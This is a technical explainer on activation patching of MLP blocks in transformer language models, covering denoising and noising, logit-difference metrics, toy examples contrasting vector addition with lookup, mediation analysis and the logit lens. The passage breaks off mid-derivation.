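# Patching MLP outputs in language models: when a near-linear computation gives a large effect and when it does not

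## What an MLP block adds and what a patch replaces

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer trained models into computations a person can follow, apply the technique mainly to transformer language models.

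Researchers often patch the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network or FFN), which is part of every transformer layer. They tend to take a large effect as evidence that the block is important for the behaviour, and a small effect as evidence that other parts of the model produce it. Both interpretations depend on how large an effect they should have expected, which follows partly from how a transformer adds up its prediction.

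### From prompt to prediction

A competent model continues the prompt "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works on. This example treats each word as one token, so the prompt has five positions. Real models often split a word into several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four for "Colosseum".

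The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, there are 32 layers and the vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block. Each block computes a vector of its own and adds it to the running vector at that position, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. At position $i$, after $L$ layers, it is

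$$r_i = e_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_i^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_i^{\ell}$$

where $e_i$ is the token's starting vector, $a_i^{\ell}$ the output of the attention block in layer $\ell$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP block.

Only attention moves information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So nothing at "The", "capital" or "of" can depend on which country follows. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "is", so anything it has computed about Poland at the fourth position must move by attention to the fifth before it can affect the answer.

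An MLP block works on one position at a time. It takes in the stream $r$ at that position, after the same layer's attention block has added its part, and computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\; g\big(W_{\text{in}}\, N(r) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

$N$ is a normalisation layer. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and other models use a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ then maps the result to a longer vector, typically four times as long as the stream. The function $g$ is nonlinear and acts on each entry separately; a common choice leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps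 large negative ones to nearly zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the vector back to the width of the stream. The terms $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are fixed offsets, which some models omit. The MLP output is $m$, and the stream becomes $r + m$.

The output $m$ is also a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Each entry of the output of $g$ is a neuron, and each neuron has a fixed output vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The input determines only how much of each vector goes into the sum. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation in which this works like a memory, with each neuron's input weights detecting a pattern and its output vector supplying the stored content. A block could then work by lookup, with an entry for Poland that yields "Warsaw" and another for France that yields "Paris". The same formula also allows a much simpler mechanism, vector addition, in which the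 block adds the same "capital of" vector for every country, and the sum of that vector and the country's own vector yields the capital. Much of the interest in patching MLP outputs comes from trying to distinguish these two mechanisms.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at "is" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that $p(w) = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. For two candidate answers the useful quantity is the logit difference,

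$$D = z_{\text{Warsaw}} - z_{\text{Paris}} = (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Paris}})\cdot N(r_{\text{final}})$$

where $u_{\text{Warsaw}}$ and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ are rows of $W_U$. A logit difference of 2 means that the model gives Warsaw about 7.4 times the probability of Paris.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability because blocks add vectors to the stream, and each added vector changes the logit difference by a fixed amount, ignoring the final normalisation. By contrast, they point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

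### The three runs of a patching experiment

To patch, a researcher needs a second prompt that resembles the first but has a different answer, here "The capital of France is". The experiment, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out, consists of three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the Poland prompt and saves the activation of interest, for instance the MLP output of layer 10 at the fourth position.
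2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on the France prompt and records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on the France prompt again, but at layer 10 and the fourth position throws away the MLP output and inserts the saved one. All later computation proceeds from there as usual.

Zhang and Nanda then express the patch effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

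$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is $+6$ in the clean run and $-4$ in the corrupted run, and the patch raises the corrupted run's difference to $-1$. The patch has recovered 3 of the 10 points between the two runs, so the share is 30 per cent, even though the patched model still ranks Paris above Warsaw. The share is typically between 0 and 1, but it is negative when restoring the output lowers the logit difference.

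A patch can recover 50 per cent of the gap between two prompts without supplying anything about Poland. If the prompts have logit differences of $+5$ and $-5$, any patch that damages the model until Warsaw and Paris score the same will recover half the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the two logits separately. A rise in the Warsaw logit is much better evidence that the patch supplied information about Poland than a fall in the Paris logit is.

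The procedure above, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, is called denoising. In noising, the researcher instead puts the France activation into the Poland run and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. The natural measure is then the share of the gap lost. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that context, while noising tests whether the activation is necessary to keep the behaviour. The two can give different results for the same block, for example when a later component needs two inputs at once or works with either one. Published work uses both directions. Zhang and Nanda test only denoising, whereas *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default.

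The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. Swapping Poland for France changes the question's argument (what it is about), while swapping "capital" for "currency" changes its function (what it asks about that argument). Heimersheim and Nanda's example is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" against "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that handle the difference between the two people, but it will miss a component that registers "political leader" or "the answer is a country", however much the model relies on it, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

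Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of swapping a word. This needs no second prompt, but there is then no definite rival answer to use in the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that the noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend swapping a word wherever a suitable swap exists.

### What the patch leaves corrupted

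The additive stream makes it possible to say exactly what a patch of an MLP output does. Just after the block, the stream at the patched position is $r_{\text{clean}} + m_{\text{clean}}$ in the clean run and $r_{\text{corrupted}} + m_{\text{corrupted}}$ in the corrupted run. In the patched run it is

$$r_{\text{corrupted}} + m_{\text{clean}}$$

The patch changes the stream by $m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$ at one position. The difference $r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{corrupted}}$, which comes from the token vector and all the earlier blocks, remains at that position. The other positions also remain corrupted. If the researcher patches an MLP output at "is", the fourth position still holds France, and attention blocks in later layers can still copy information about France from there. Later modules all recompute their outputs from this mixture of the two prompts.

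The block computed $m_{\text{clean}}$ from clean inputs, so the patch can include the results of earlier computation as well as the block's own. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Patching the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the circuit also needs the attention head, whose output is still corrupted. One MLP patch can therefore have a large effect even when most of the computation happened before the block.

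Patching the residual stream is a far stronger intervention, because it replaces the sum $r + m$ and with it every contribution that any module has made at that position so far. The PatchLens software patches the stream in this way. In one of its examples, the user inserts the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of a prompt about the Colosseum, and the prediction changes from Rome to Paris. Success is guaranteed at the two ends of the network. Replacing the fourth position's stream before the first layer turns the France prompt into the Poland prompt, and replacing the last position's stream after the last layer gives the unembedding the clean vector. Both patches recover exactly 100 per cent of the gap whatever the model does in between, which patching a single MLP output does not guarantee.

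Ablation overwrites the MLP output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, so it doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher then checks which of the model's behaviors fail.

| Intervention | What it overwrites | What it puts there | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output patch | $m$ at one layer and position | $m$ from the other run | The stream entering the block; other positions |
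| Residual stream patch | $r + m$ at one layer and position | The whole sum from the other run | Other positions |
| Zero ablation | $m$ | Zeros | The stream entering the block; other positions |
| Mean ablation | $m$ | The average of $m$ over a dataset | The stream entering the block; other positions |

Ablation removes everything the block contributes, including anything that is the same for every country or related to the text being in English. It can therefore show that a block matters without showing that it matters for Poland in particular. Zeros are also an unusual input for later layers, and part of the damage may come from that alone.

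### Three meanings of "near-linear"

The additive structure of the residual stream determines how a patch changes the stream at the point of patching, but it doesn't determine how the later blocks' outputs will change. Elhage and colleagues write that the stream has a "deeply linear structure", but this doesn't mean that a transformer is close to linear or that a patch's effect is easy to predict. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* correctly objects that the stream is linear only in the outputs of the blocks. This linearity is of little use because adding a vector at one layer changes the input to later blocks, and their outputs then change nonlinearly. Predicting the size of a patch's effect therefore requires a further claim, and there are three candidates, which people often confuse.

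One is that the block is linear, meaning that its output is close to $A\,N(r) + b$ for some fixed matrix $A$ and fixed vector $b$. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) describes a direct test of this, which fits $A$ and $b$ by least squares to a block's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of text. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, runs a similar test on three small models and finds some blocks almost perfectly linear and others far from it. The first test uses the normalised stream $N(r)$ as the input. Doubling the raw stream $r$ barely changes $N(r)$, so even a block that passes this test perfectly is not a linear function of $r$.

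Another claim is that the block performs vector addition, meaning that its output is close to the same vector $v$ for every prompt that asks for a capital. The claim covers only that family of prompts, and the block may do something else for prompts that ask about currencies.

The remaining claim, linear readout, is that the logit difference $D$ is close to a linear function of the stream at the patched layer, so that adding a vector $\delta$ changes $D$ by about $w \cdot \delta$ for a fixed vector $w$. This is nearly true after the last MLP block, since only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. Elhage and colleagues show that, apart from the division by the standard deviation, the normalisation is a fixed linear map plus an offset, so the approximation is good as long as the patch does not change that standard deviation much. At earlier layers, the patch still has a direct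 effect, which reaches the output without passing through later modules, but it also changes the outputs of those modules. Whether those changes add up to a linear effect has to be tested empirically.

None of the three claims implies another. A linear block need not add a constant vector, because a matrix can send Poland's vector towards Warsaw and France's towards Paris, and the layers above the block can still be nonlinear. A block that adds the same vector for every country need not be linear, because it may add that vector only when the prompt asks for a capital. The layers that receive the vector may also respond to it nonlinearly. A linear readout is compatible with any block, because the path from the last MLP block's output to the logits is the same even if that block is highly nonlinear or acts as a lookup table.

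Knowing that an MLP block is "near-linear" is therefore not enough to predict what patching its output should do. If a researcher replaces the block's output in the France run with its output from the Poland run, what share of the gap should the patch recover under each of these claims?

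## What a linear calculation predicts

Of the three claims, linear readout is the one that gives a number directly. Let $x = r + m$ be the stream at the patched position just after the MLP block. Under a linear readout the logit difference is

$$D = w \cdot x + c$$

where $w$ is a fixed vector and $c$ collects everything that does not depend on $x$, such as the contribution of other positions. The patch replaces $m_{\text{corrupted}}$ with $m_{\text{clean}}$ and changes neither $r_{\text{corrupted}}$ nor $c$, so

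$$D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}} = w \cdot (m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Only the two output vectors matter, however the block computed them.

The share recovered also depends on the rest of the gap. If $\Delta$ stands for the clean value minus the corrupted value, then

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{w \cdot \Delta m}{w \cdot \Delta r + w \cdot \Delta m + \Delta c}$$

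The patch leaves $\Delta r$ and $\Delta c$ corrupted, so it recovers the full gap only if their contributions cancel or are both zero. If their combined contribution has the opposite sign to the gap, the block's share exceeds 100 per cent. For example, if the block contributes $+6$ and everything else contributes $-2$, the gap is 4 and the block's share is 150 per cent.

A patch has a large effect only if the two outputs differ along $w$. In a stream with 4,096 entries, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so even a long difference vector may barely change the logit difference. The vector $w$ also depends on which two tokens the researcher compares, so the same patch can have a large effect on one pair and none on another.

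The formula predicts that noising and denoising have effects of the same size. Putting the corrupted output into the clean run lowers $D$ by $w \cdot (m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}})$, and denoising raises it by the same amount. The formula also predicts that effects add for modules in parallel, meaning modules that do not receive each other's outputs, like two attention heads in the same layer. Patching both heads changes the stream by the sum of their differences, so $D$ changes by the sum of their effects.

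### Two countries in two coordinates

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes an MLP output that turns Poland into Warsaw and, in another prompt, China into Beijing. We can work out what patching would find in such a case using a toy model whose residual stream has two coordinates. The toy model uses made-up numbers and leaves out normalisation and all later layers.

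The first coordinate says which country the text is about, positive for Poland and negative for China. The second is negative for the name of a country and positive for the name of a capital. The unembedding rows are $(1,-1)$ for "Poland", $(-1,-1)$ for "China", $(1,1)$ for "Warsaw" and $(-1,1)$ for "Beijing". Before the MLP block the stream is $(2,-1)$ in a prompt about Poland and $(-2,-1)$ in a prompt about China. The block works by vector addition: it adds $(0,3)$ whenever the prompt asks for a capital, and $(0,0)$ otherwise. (A real stream would need further coordinates to record what the prompt asks.) Multiplying each stream by the four rows gives the logits:

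| Prompt | Stream after the block | Poland | China | Warsaw | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, no capital asked for | $(2,-1)$ | **3** | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Capital of Poland | $(2,2)$ | 0 | −4 | **4** | 0 |
| China, no capital asked for | $(-2,-1)$ | −1 | **3** | −3 | 1 |
| Capital of China | $(-2,2)$ | −4 | 0 | 0 | **4** |

Suppose a researcher patches the block's output from "capital of Poland" into the China prompt that asks for no capital. The stream moves from $(-2,-1)$ to $(-2,2)$, and the model's answer changes from China to Beijing. The answer is Beijing rather than Warsaw because the patched output contains nothing about Poland.

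The measured size of this effect depends on which two tokens are compared. The logit of Beijing minus that of China rises from $-2$ to $4$, because $w$ is $(0,2)$ and $w \cdot (0,3) = 6$. For Beijing minus Warsaw, $w$ is $(-2,0)$ and the product is zero, so the difference stays at 4. A researcher who tracked only the two capitals would report that the patch did nothing, even though it changed the model's answer.

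Next, the researcher patches the output from the Poland question into the China question. The output is $(0,3)$ in both runs, so the patch changes nothing and recovers 0 per cent of the gap. Yet the model needs the block to answer either question. When the researcher replaces the output with zeros, the Poland stream stays at $(2,-1)$ and the model answers "Poland". Even this ablation does not change Warsaw minus Beijing, which stays at 4. Mean ablation also shows no effect if the researcher averages over capital questions only, because the average is the same $(0,3)$ that it replaces.

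If the block instead works by lookup, it adds $(4,3)$ for Poland and $(-4,3)$ for China when the prompt asks for a capital. The stream after the block is then $(6,2)$ in the clean run and $(-6,2)$ in the corrupted run, and Warsaw minus Beijing is $12$ and $-12$. Patching the Poland output into the China run gives $(-2,-1) + (4,3) = (2,2)$, and the model answers Warsaw. The difference rises by 16 to $4$, which is two thirds of the 24-point gap between the runs. The remaining third is not recovered because the stream entering the block still represents China.

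### Swapping the argument and the function

The toy's two mechanisms behave identically in normal use, and they come apart only under some patches. In Heimersheim and Nanda's prompts about where the Colosseum is, replacing it with the Louvre swaps only the argument, and replacing "the city of" with "the country of" swaps only the function. In the toy, the output from "capital of Poland" has these effects:

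| Patched into | What differs from the source prompt | Vector addition | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Argument | Stays at Beijing; 0 per cent recovered | Changes to Warsaw; 67 per cent recovered |
| Poland, no capital asked for | Function | Changes to Warsaw | Changes to Warsaw |
| China, no capital asked for | Both | Changes to Beijing | Changes to Warsaw |

Swapping only the function cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, because either kind of block restores the whole difference between Warsaw and Poland. A researcher who ran only this swap might conclude that the block stores the capital of Poland when it does not. Swapping only the argument does distinguish them, but a null result is ambiguous, because a block with no role in the task would also recover 0 per cent. To identify vector addition, a researcher needs both results, a large effect when the function changes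 and no effect when the argument changes.

The two mechanisms give different answers when both are changed at once, but this test can still mislead a researcher who looks only at the top answer. Suppose the block adds $(1,3)$ for Poland, so its output carries a little information about the country. Patching that output into the China prompt that asks for no capital gives $(-1,2)$, and Beijing still wins by 3 to 1. Vector addition predicts the same answer, but Beijing's lead over Warsaw has fallen from 4 to 2. The logit difference between the two capitals is the right measure for detecting this country information, although it was useless for detecting the block's main contribution.

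A patch that produces Warsaw does not show that the block performs a lookup. The lookup block in the toy model adds $4$ where the incoming stream has $2$ and $-4$ where it has $-2$, but a matrix that doubles the first coordinate would do the same. With only two countries, no patch can distinguish a block that has memorised two capitals from one that amplifies a difference in its input.

### Counting one difference twice

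Amplification complicates the shares even if the whole network is linear. Suppose the stream has a single coordinate, which is also the score. An earlier module sets it to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An MLP block then doubles its input and adds the result to the stream, so the final score is $1 + 2 = 3$ in the clean run and $0$ in the corrupted run.

Patching the MLP output into the corrupted run gives $0 + 2 = 2$, or two thirds of the gap. Patching the stream before the block sets it to $1$, and the MLP then adds $2$ as usual, so the score is $3$ and the whole gap is recovered. The two shares sum to $5/3$, even though the earlier module made the only difference between the runs. Without that difference, the MLP would have added zero in both runs.

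The excess comes from double counting. The earlier module's contribution adds 1 point to the score directly and 2 points through the block. Patching upstream counts all 3 points, and patching the MLP output counts the 2 points again. Counting only the direct contributions gives one third for the earlier module and two thirds for the MLP, which sum to 1. Those fractions measure how much each module adds directly to the score, but they don't show where the information came from.

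More blocks make this worse. With twelve such blocks in a row, each triples the running total, and the final score is $3^{12}$. The clean output of block $k$ is $2 \cdot 3^{k-1}$, and the remaining $12-k$ blocks each triple it, so patching any one block yields $2 \cdot 3^{11}$, or two thirds of the gap. Patching the blocks one at a time would therefore give twelve recoveries of 67 per cent, a total of 800 per cent, even though each block only amplifies its input. The problem is harder to notice when the amplification is weaker. If each block adds only a tenth of what it receives, each patch recovers about 9 per cent, and the twelve shares sum to a plausible-looking 109 per cent.

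The same overlap affects noising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured it in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must supply "Mary" after a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Overwriting the outputs of those 26 heads with corrupted ones lowers the logit difference by about 4.8, and doing the same to the other 118 lowers it by 1.4. These effects add up to about 6.2, but overwriting all 144 together lowers the logit difference by only 3.7.

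That shortfall could have two causes. Heads in later layers read from heads in earlier ones, so their individual effects overlap as they do in the linear chain. Later layers may also respond nonlinearly. The totals don't distinguish between these causes. The overlap is easier to recognise in pairs of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied 36 pairs, each with one head that detects the repeated name and one that uses this information later. In every pair, ablating either head reduced the effect of the other.

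### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, which statisticians used long before transformer patching, addresses the same problem. It divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To find the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. To find the direct effect, one would give the drug but hold aspirin at the amount each patient would take without the drug.

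No trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A language model has no such limitation, and Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to bring the method to language models. The prompt is the treatment and an internal component is the mediator. If $D(p, m)$ is the logit difference on prompt $p$ with the MLP output set to $m$, Pearl's definitions become

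$$\text{indirect effect} = D(p_{\text{corrupted}}, m_{\text{clean}}) - D(p_{\text{corrupted}}, m_{\text{corrupted}})$$

$$\text{direct effect} = D(p_{\text{clean}}, m_{\text{corrupted}}) - D(p_{\text{corrupted}}, m_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The indirect effect is the effect of a denoising patch, and the direct effect is the gap that remains after noising. In the linear chain, the indirect effect is 2 and the direct effect is 1. In the lookup toy, they are 16 and 8.

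Pearl proves that the total effect of going from corrupted to clean always equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of going back from clean to corrupted. In a linear system, noising and denoising agree, so reversing the change flips the sign of the direct effect but keeps its size. The total effect is then the sum of the indirect and direct effects of going from corrupted to clean.

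"Direct effect" has two meanings here. In Pearl's sense, it is the prompt's influence that bypasses the patched block, while a module's direct effect is the part of its own influence that bypasses later modules. In the linear chain, the earlier module has a total effect of 3 and a direct effect of 1. The MLP block's entire effect of 2 is direct because no module comes after it.

Vig and colleagues tested whether the linear sum holds in GPT-2. They gave the model sentences such as "The nurse said that", replaced "nurse" with "man", and measured the change in the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", which rose from 0.14 to 13.1 in this example. For attention heads, they used longer sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people. In these tests, the direct and indirect effects summed approximately to the total, which surprised them because the model is highly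 nonlinear. The sum of the individual heads' effects was also close to the effect of intervening on all heads together, differing by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent depending on the model and dataset.

The result was very different for neurons, which Vig and colleagues define as single entries of a layer's hidden state. In GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that neurons "combine synergistically", but this conclusion is much weaker than it looks because of how they measure effects. They report the proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities. That ratio is $e^D$, so contributions that add in the logit difference $D$ multiply in the ratio. Suppose 1,000 neurons each raise $D$ by 0.00473, with no interaction. Their individual effects sum to only 4.7, but together they multiply the ratio by about 113, which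 is an effect of roughly 112. This calculation is rough, because the published figures average over many prompts and the neurons come from several layers in series, but it shows that the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 doesn't require synergy. The measure also helps explain why the heads' effects added so well. Their total effect was only 0.25 for GPT-2 small, and for changes that small, adding and multiplying give almost the same result.

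### Whether the readout is linear

The calculation so far has assumed a linear readout. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture doesn't justify this assumption, though people sometimes think it does because every block adds its output to the stream. The stream at any layer is a sum of earlier outputs, each with weight 1. But in an ordinary network with no residual connections, the state at any layer is also a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on all the others. If being a weighted sum of earlier outputs made transformers linear in a useful sense, every other neural network would be linear in that sense too.

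This is right about linearity, but the weights do matter for patching. In a network without residual connections, a layer's output is the whole state, so patching it at every position fully restores the clean run. In a transformer, the patched vector is added to a corrupted residual stream, and the formula includes the term $\Delta r$ only because of this addition.

Hewitt accepts that the log-probabilities are linear in the last layer's vector, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. He also accepts that adding vectors at earlier layers often changes behaviour in predictable ways, perhaps because residual connections make additive functions easier to learn. He treats this second claim as an empirical finding that has to be shown separately for each method. For patching, that means measuring the readout.

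The final normalisation can make even the last step nonlinear. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of calculating an attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. The exact method subtracts the head's output from the final stream and normalises again. The linear method keeps the original standard deviation and multiplies the head's output through to the logit. In GPT-2 small, the two results differed by 49 per cent of the average effect size. The difference was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation, because nothing nonlinear remains on that path.

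This error is probably smaller when a patching experiment measures a logit difference. Setting aside the normalisation's fixed offset, the linear method's error is the score produced by the rest of the stream multiplied by the change in the reciprocal of the standard deviation. That score can be large for a single logit but is often small for the difference between two close candidates. Patching also replaces an output with one from a similar prompt, which should change the standard deviation less than removing the output would. Still, the 49 per cent figure is a reason not to ignore the final normalisation.

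For earlier layers, Vaidvanathan and colleagues supply a check that needs only four runs: clean, corrupted, denoised and noised. They define the interaction as

$$I = D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{denoised}} - D_{\text{noised}} + D_{\text{corrupted}}$$

which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. (They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, a name that Pearl gives to the denoising effect.) The linear chain gives $3 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 0$. If a later module produces a score of 1 only when it receives both the patched component and something else in the clean state, then both patched runs score 0 and $I = 1$. If either is enough, both patched runs score 1 and $I = -1$.

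They prove that $I$ is zero when the path from the patched component to the score is affine (linear plus a constant). For smooth functions, they also bound its size by the product of how far the patched output moves between the prompts, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. Two very similar prompts can therefore pass the check even if the model is strongly nonlinear elsewhere. They use this to explain why the heads in Vig and colleagues' study behaved so linearly, since those prompts differ only in one pronoun.

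They ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by the effect of noising each one and again by the effect of denoising it, then compared the two rankings. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced them with three unrelated names. The correlation was lower still in larger models, at 0.15 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on a task about completing years in GPT-2 XL. The linear prediction fails badly for head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, where denoising raises the logit difference by 2.58 but noising lowers it by only 0.29.

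Results are much better on artificial test models. Researchers often evaluate patching methods on small transformers compiled from a known program, with each variable kept in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically zero interaction for every component and every pair of inputs. Doing well on these models is therefore little evidence that a method can handle interactions.

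A zero interaction shows only that the patched output and the rest of the stream do not affect each other's contribution. Either could still have a nonlinear effect of its own. To test for this, a researcher can run a half-size patch, which adds half of $m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$, and check whether $D$ moves half as far as it does with the full patch. The GPT-2 figures above all concern attention heads, so applying the formula to an MLP output requires running the noising and half-size patches on that output.

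## Moving an MLP vector from one prompt to another

In the toy capitals example, moving an MLP output into a prompt that does not ask for a capital completely changes the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They first read the model's prediction after every layer to find a block that turns a country into its capital.

### Reading the prediction at every layer

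The method treats a layer in the middle of the network as if it were the last one. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after layer $\ell$:

$$z^{\ell} = W_U\, N(r^{\ell})$$

The token with the highest logit is the one the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens needs no training, but it misses information that later layers have yet to convert into a prediction. In GPT-2 Medium, it produces nonsense for the first twelve layers.

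Merullo and colleagues gave the model one worked example, the capital of Somalia, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Counting layers from 0, the lens's top token is "Poland" after layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. After layer 19's attention block but before its MLP block, the top token is still "Poland", so the MLP output causes the change. The same sequence, first the argument and then the answer, appears when the model has to capitalise a colour word or put a verb into the past tense. It also appears in other models, the largest with 176 billion parameters, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.

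The sequence disappears when the prompt already states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" becomes the top prediction at layer 16 and "Poland" never does, presumably because attention copies the answer directly from the prompt.

The logit difference between Warsaw and Poland rises gradually over several layers. The top token switches at layer 19 because Warsaw's logit overtakes Poland's there. This doesn't mean that layer 19's MLP block contributes much more than the blocks around it.

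Attention heads also help turn a country into its capital. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 small, the country becomes noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. Two attention heads move the country's name to the last position, and part of the conversion into a capital already happens inside a head. Ferrando and colleagues describe the later MLP blocks as strengthening the relevant heads' contributions and adding a vector that points towards the capital.

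### The transplant

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the layer 19 MLP output from the question about Poland also works on other countries. They saved this output as a vector $v$, then built prompts that repeat three random words and a country, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model should continue the pattern with "China", and nothing in the prompt mentions capitals. They replaced the outputs of the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 23, the last six in the model, with $v$. The attention blocks ran as usual.

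In their illustrated example "Beijing" rises to the top. Across 248 countries and territories, the average rank of the correct capital improves from about 10th to about 3rd, and for US states from about 17th to 4th. They did the same with one vector for uppercasing and one for the past tense, each taken from a single prompt:

| Task | Target ranked first | No real effect | No real effect on a second test set |
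|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% | 37% | 20% (US states) |
| Uppercasing | 53.5% | 4% | 5% (words other than colours) |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% | 22% (irregular verbs) |

Merullo and colleagues average the reciprocal of the rank, so a first place counts as 1, a tenth place as 0.1 and a hundredth place as 0.01. An average rank of "3rd" corresponds to a mean reciprocal of about 1/3. For capitals, the 21.3 per cent of first places contribute 0.213 to that mean, so the remaining cases average about 0.15, or roughly 7th place. For the past tense, first places contribute only 0.078, and the remaining cases average between 3rd and 4th place. The vector therefore moves most past-tense forms close to first place but not into it, while the results for capitals are much more mixed.

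When the transplant fails, the top token usually remains the country, but sometimes it becomes the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium has only weak associations between some rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. The transplant also works less well when the target word consists of several tokens. For example, "Purple" splits into "Pur" and "ple", and it is not obvious why a vector that capitalises whole words would turn "purple" into "Pur".

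The successes are good evidence for vector addition. The saved output came from a question about Poland, but the model answers "Beijing" rather than "Warsaw", just as the toy's vector-addition block does when both the argument and the function change. The patch restored the function, "give the capital", and the destination prompt supplied the argument. By the late layers, the repeated pattern has already put "China" at the top of the stream. The link between China and Beijing must also come from the destination run, because $v$ contains nothing specific to China. These successes therefore don't show that layer 19 stores the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. As in the toy, however, the top answer alone can't rule out a small remnant of Poland in $v$.

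The transplant could work by having $v$ raise the score of every capital while the stream favours everything related to China. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds this kind of division among attention heads on prompts like "plays the sport of". Some heads raise the scores of facts about the subject, even facts the prompt doesn't ask for. Others respond to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of sports. Both kinds of head contribute to the correct answer's score.

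### Inserting six copies and deleting six outputs

The transplant is not a single-block patch of the kind that the linear calculation covers. Ignoring changes in the attention outputs, the stream after the last layer becomes

$$r_{\text{patched}} \approx r_{\text{final}} + 6v - \sum_{\ell=18}^{23} m^{\ell}$$

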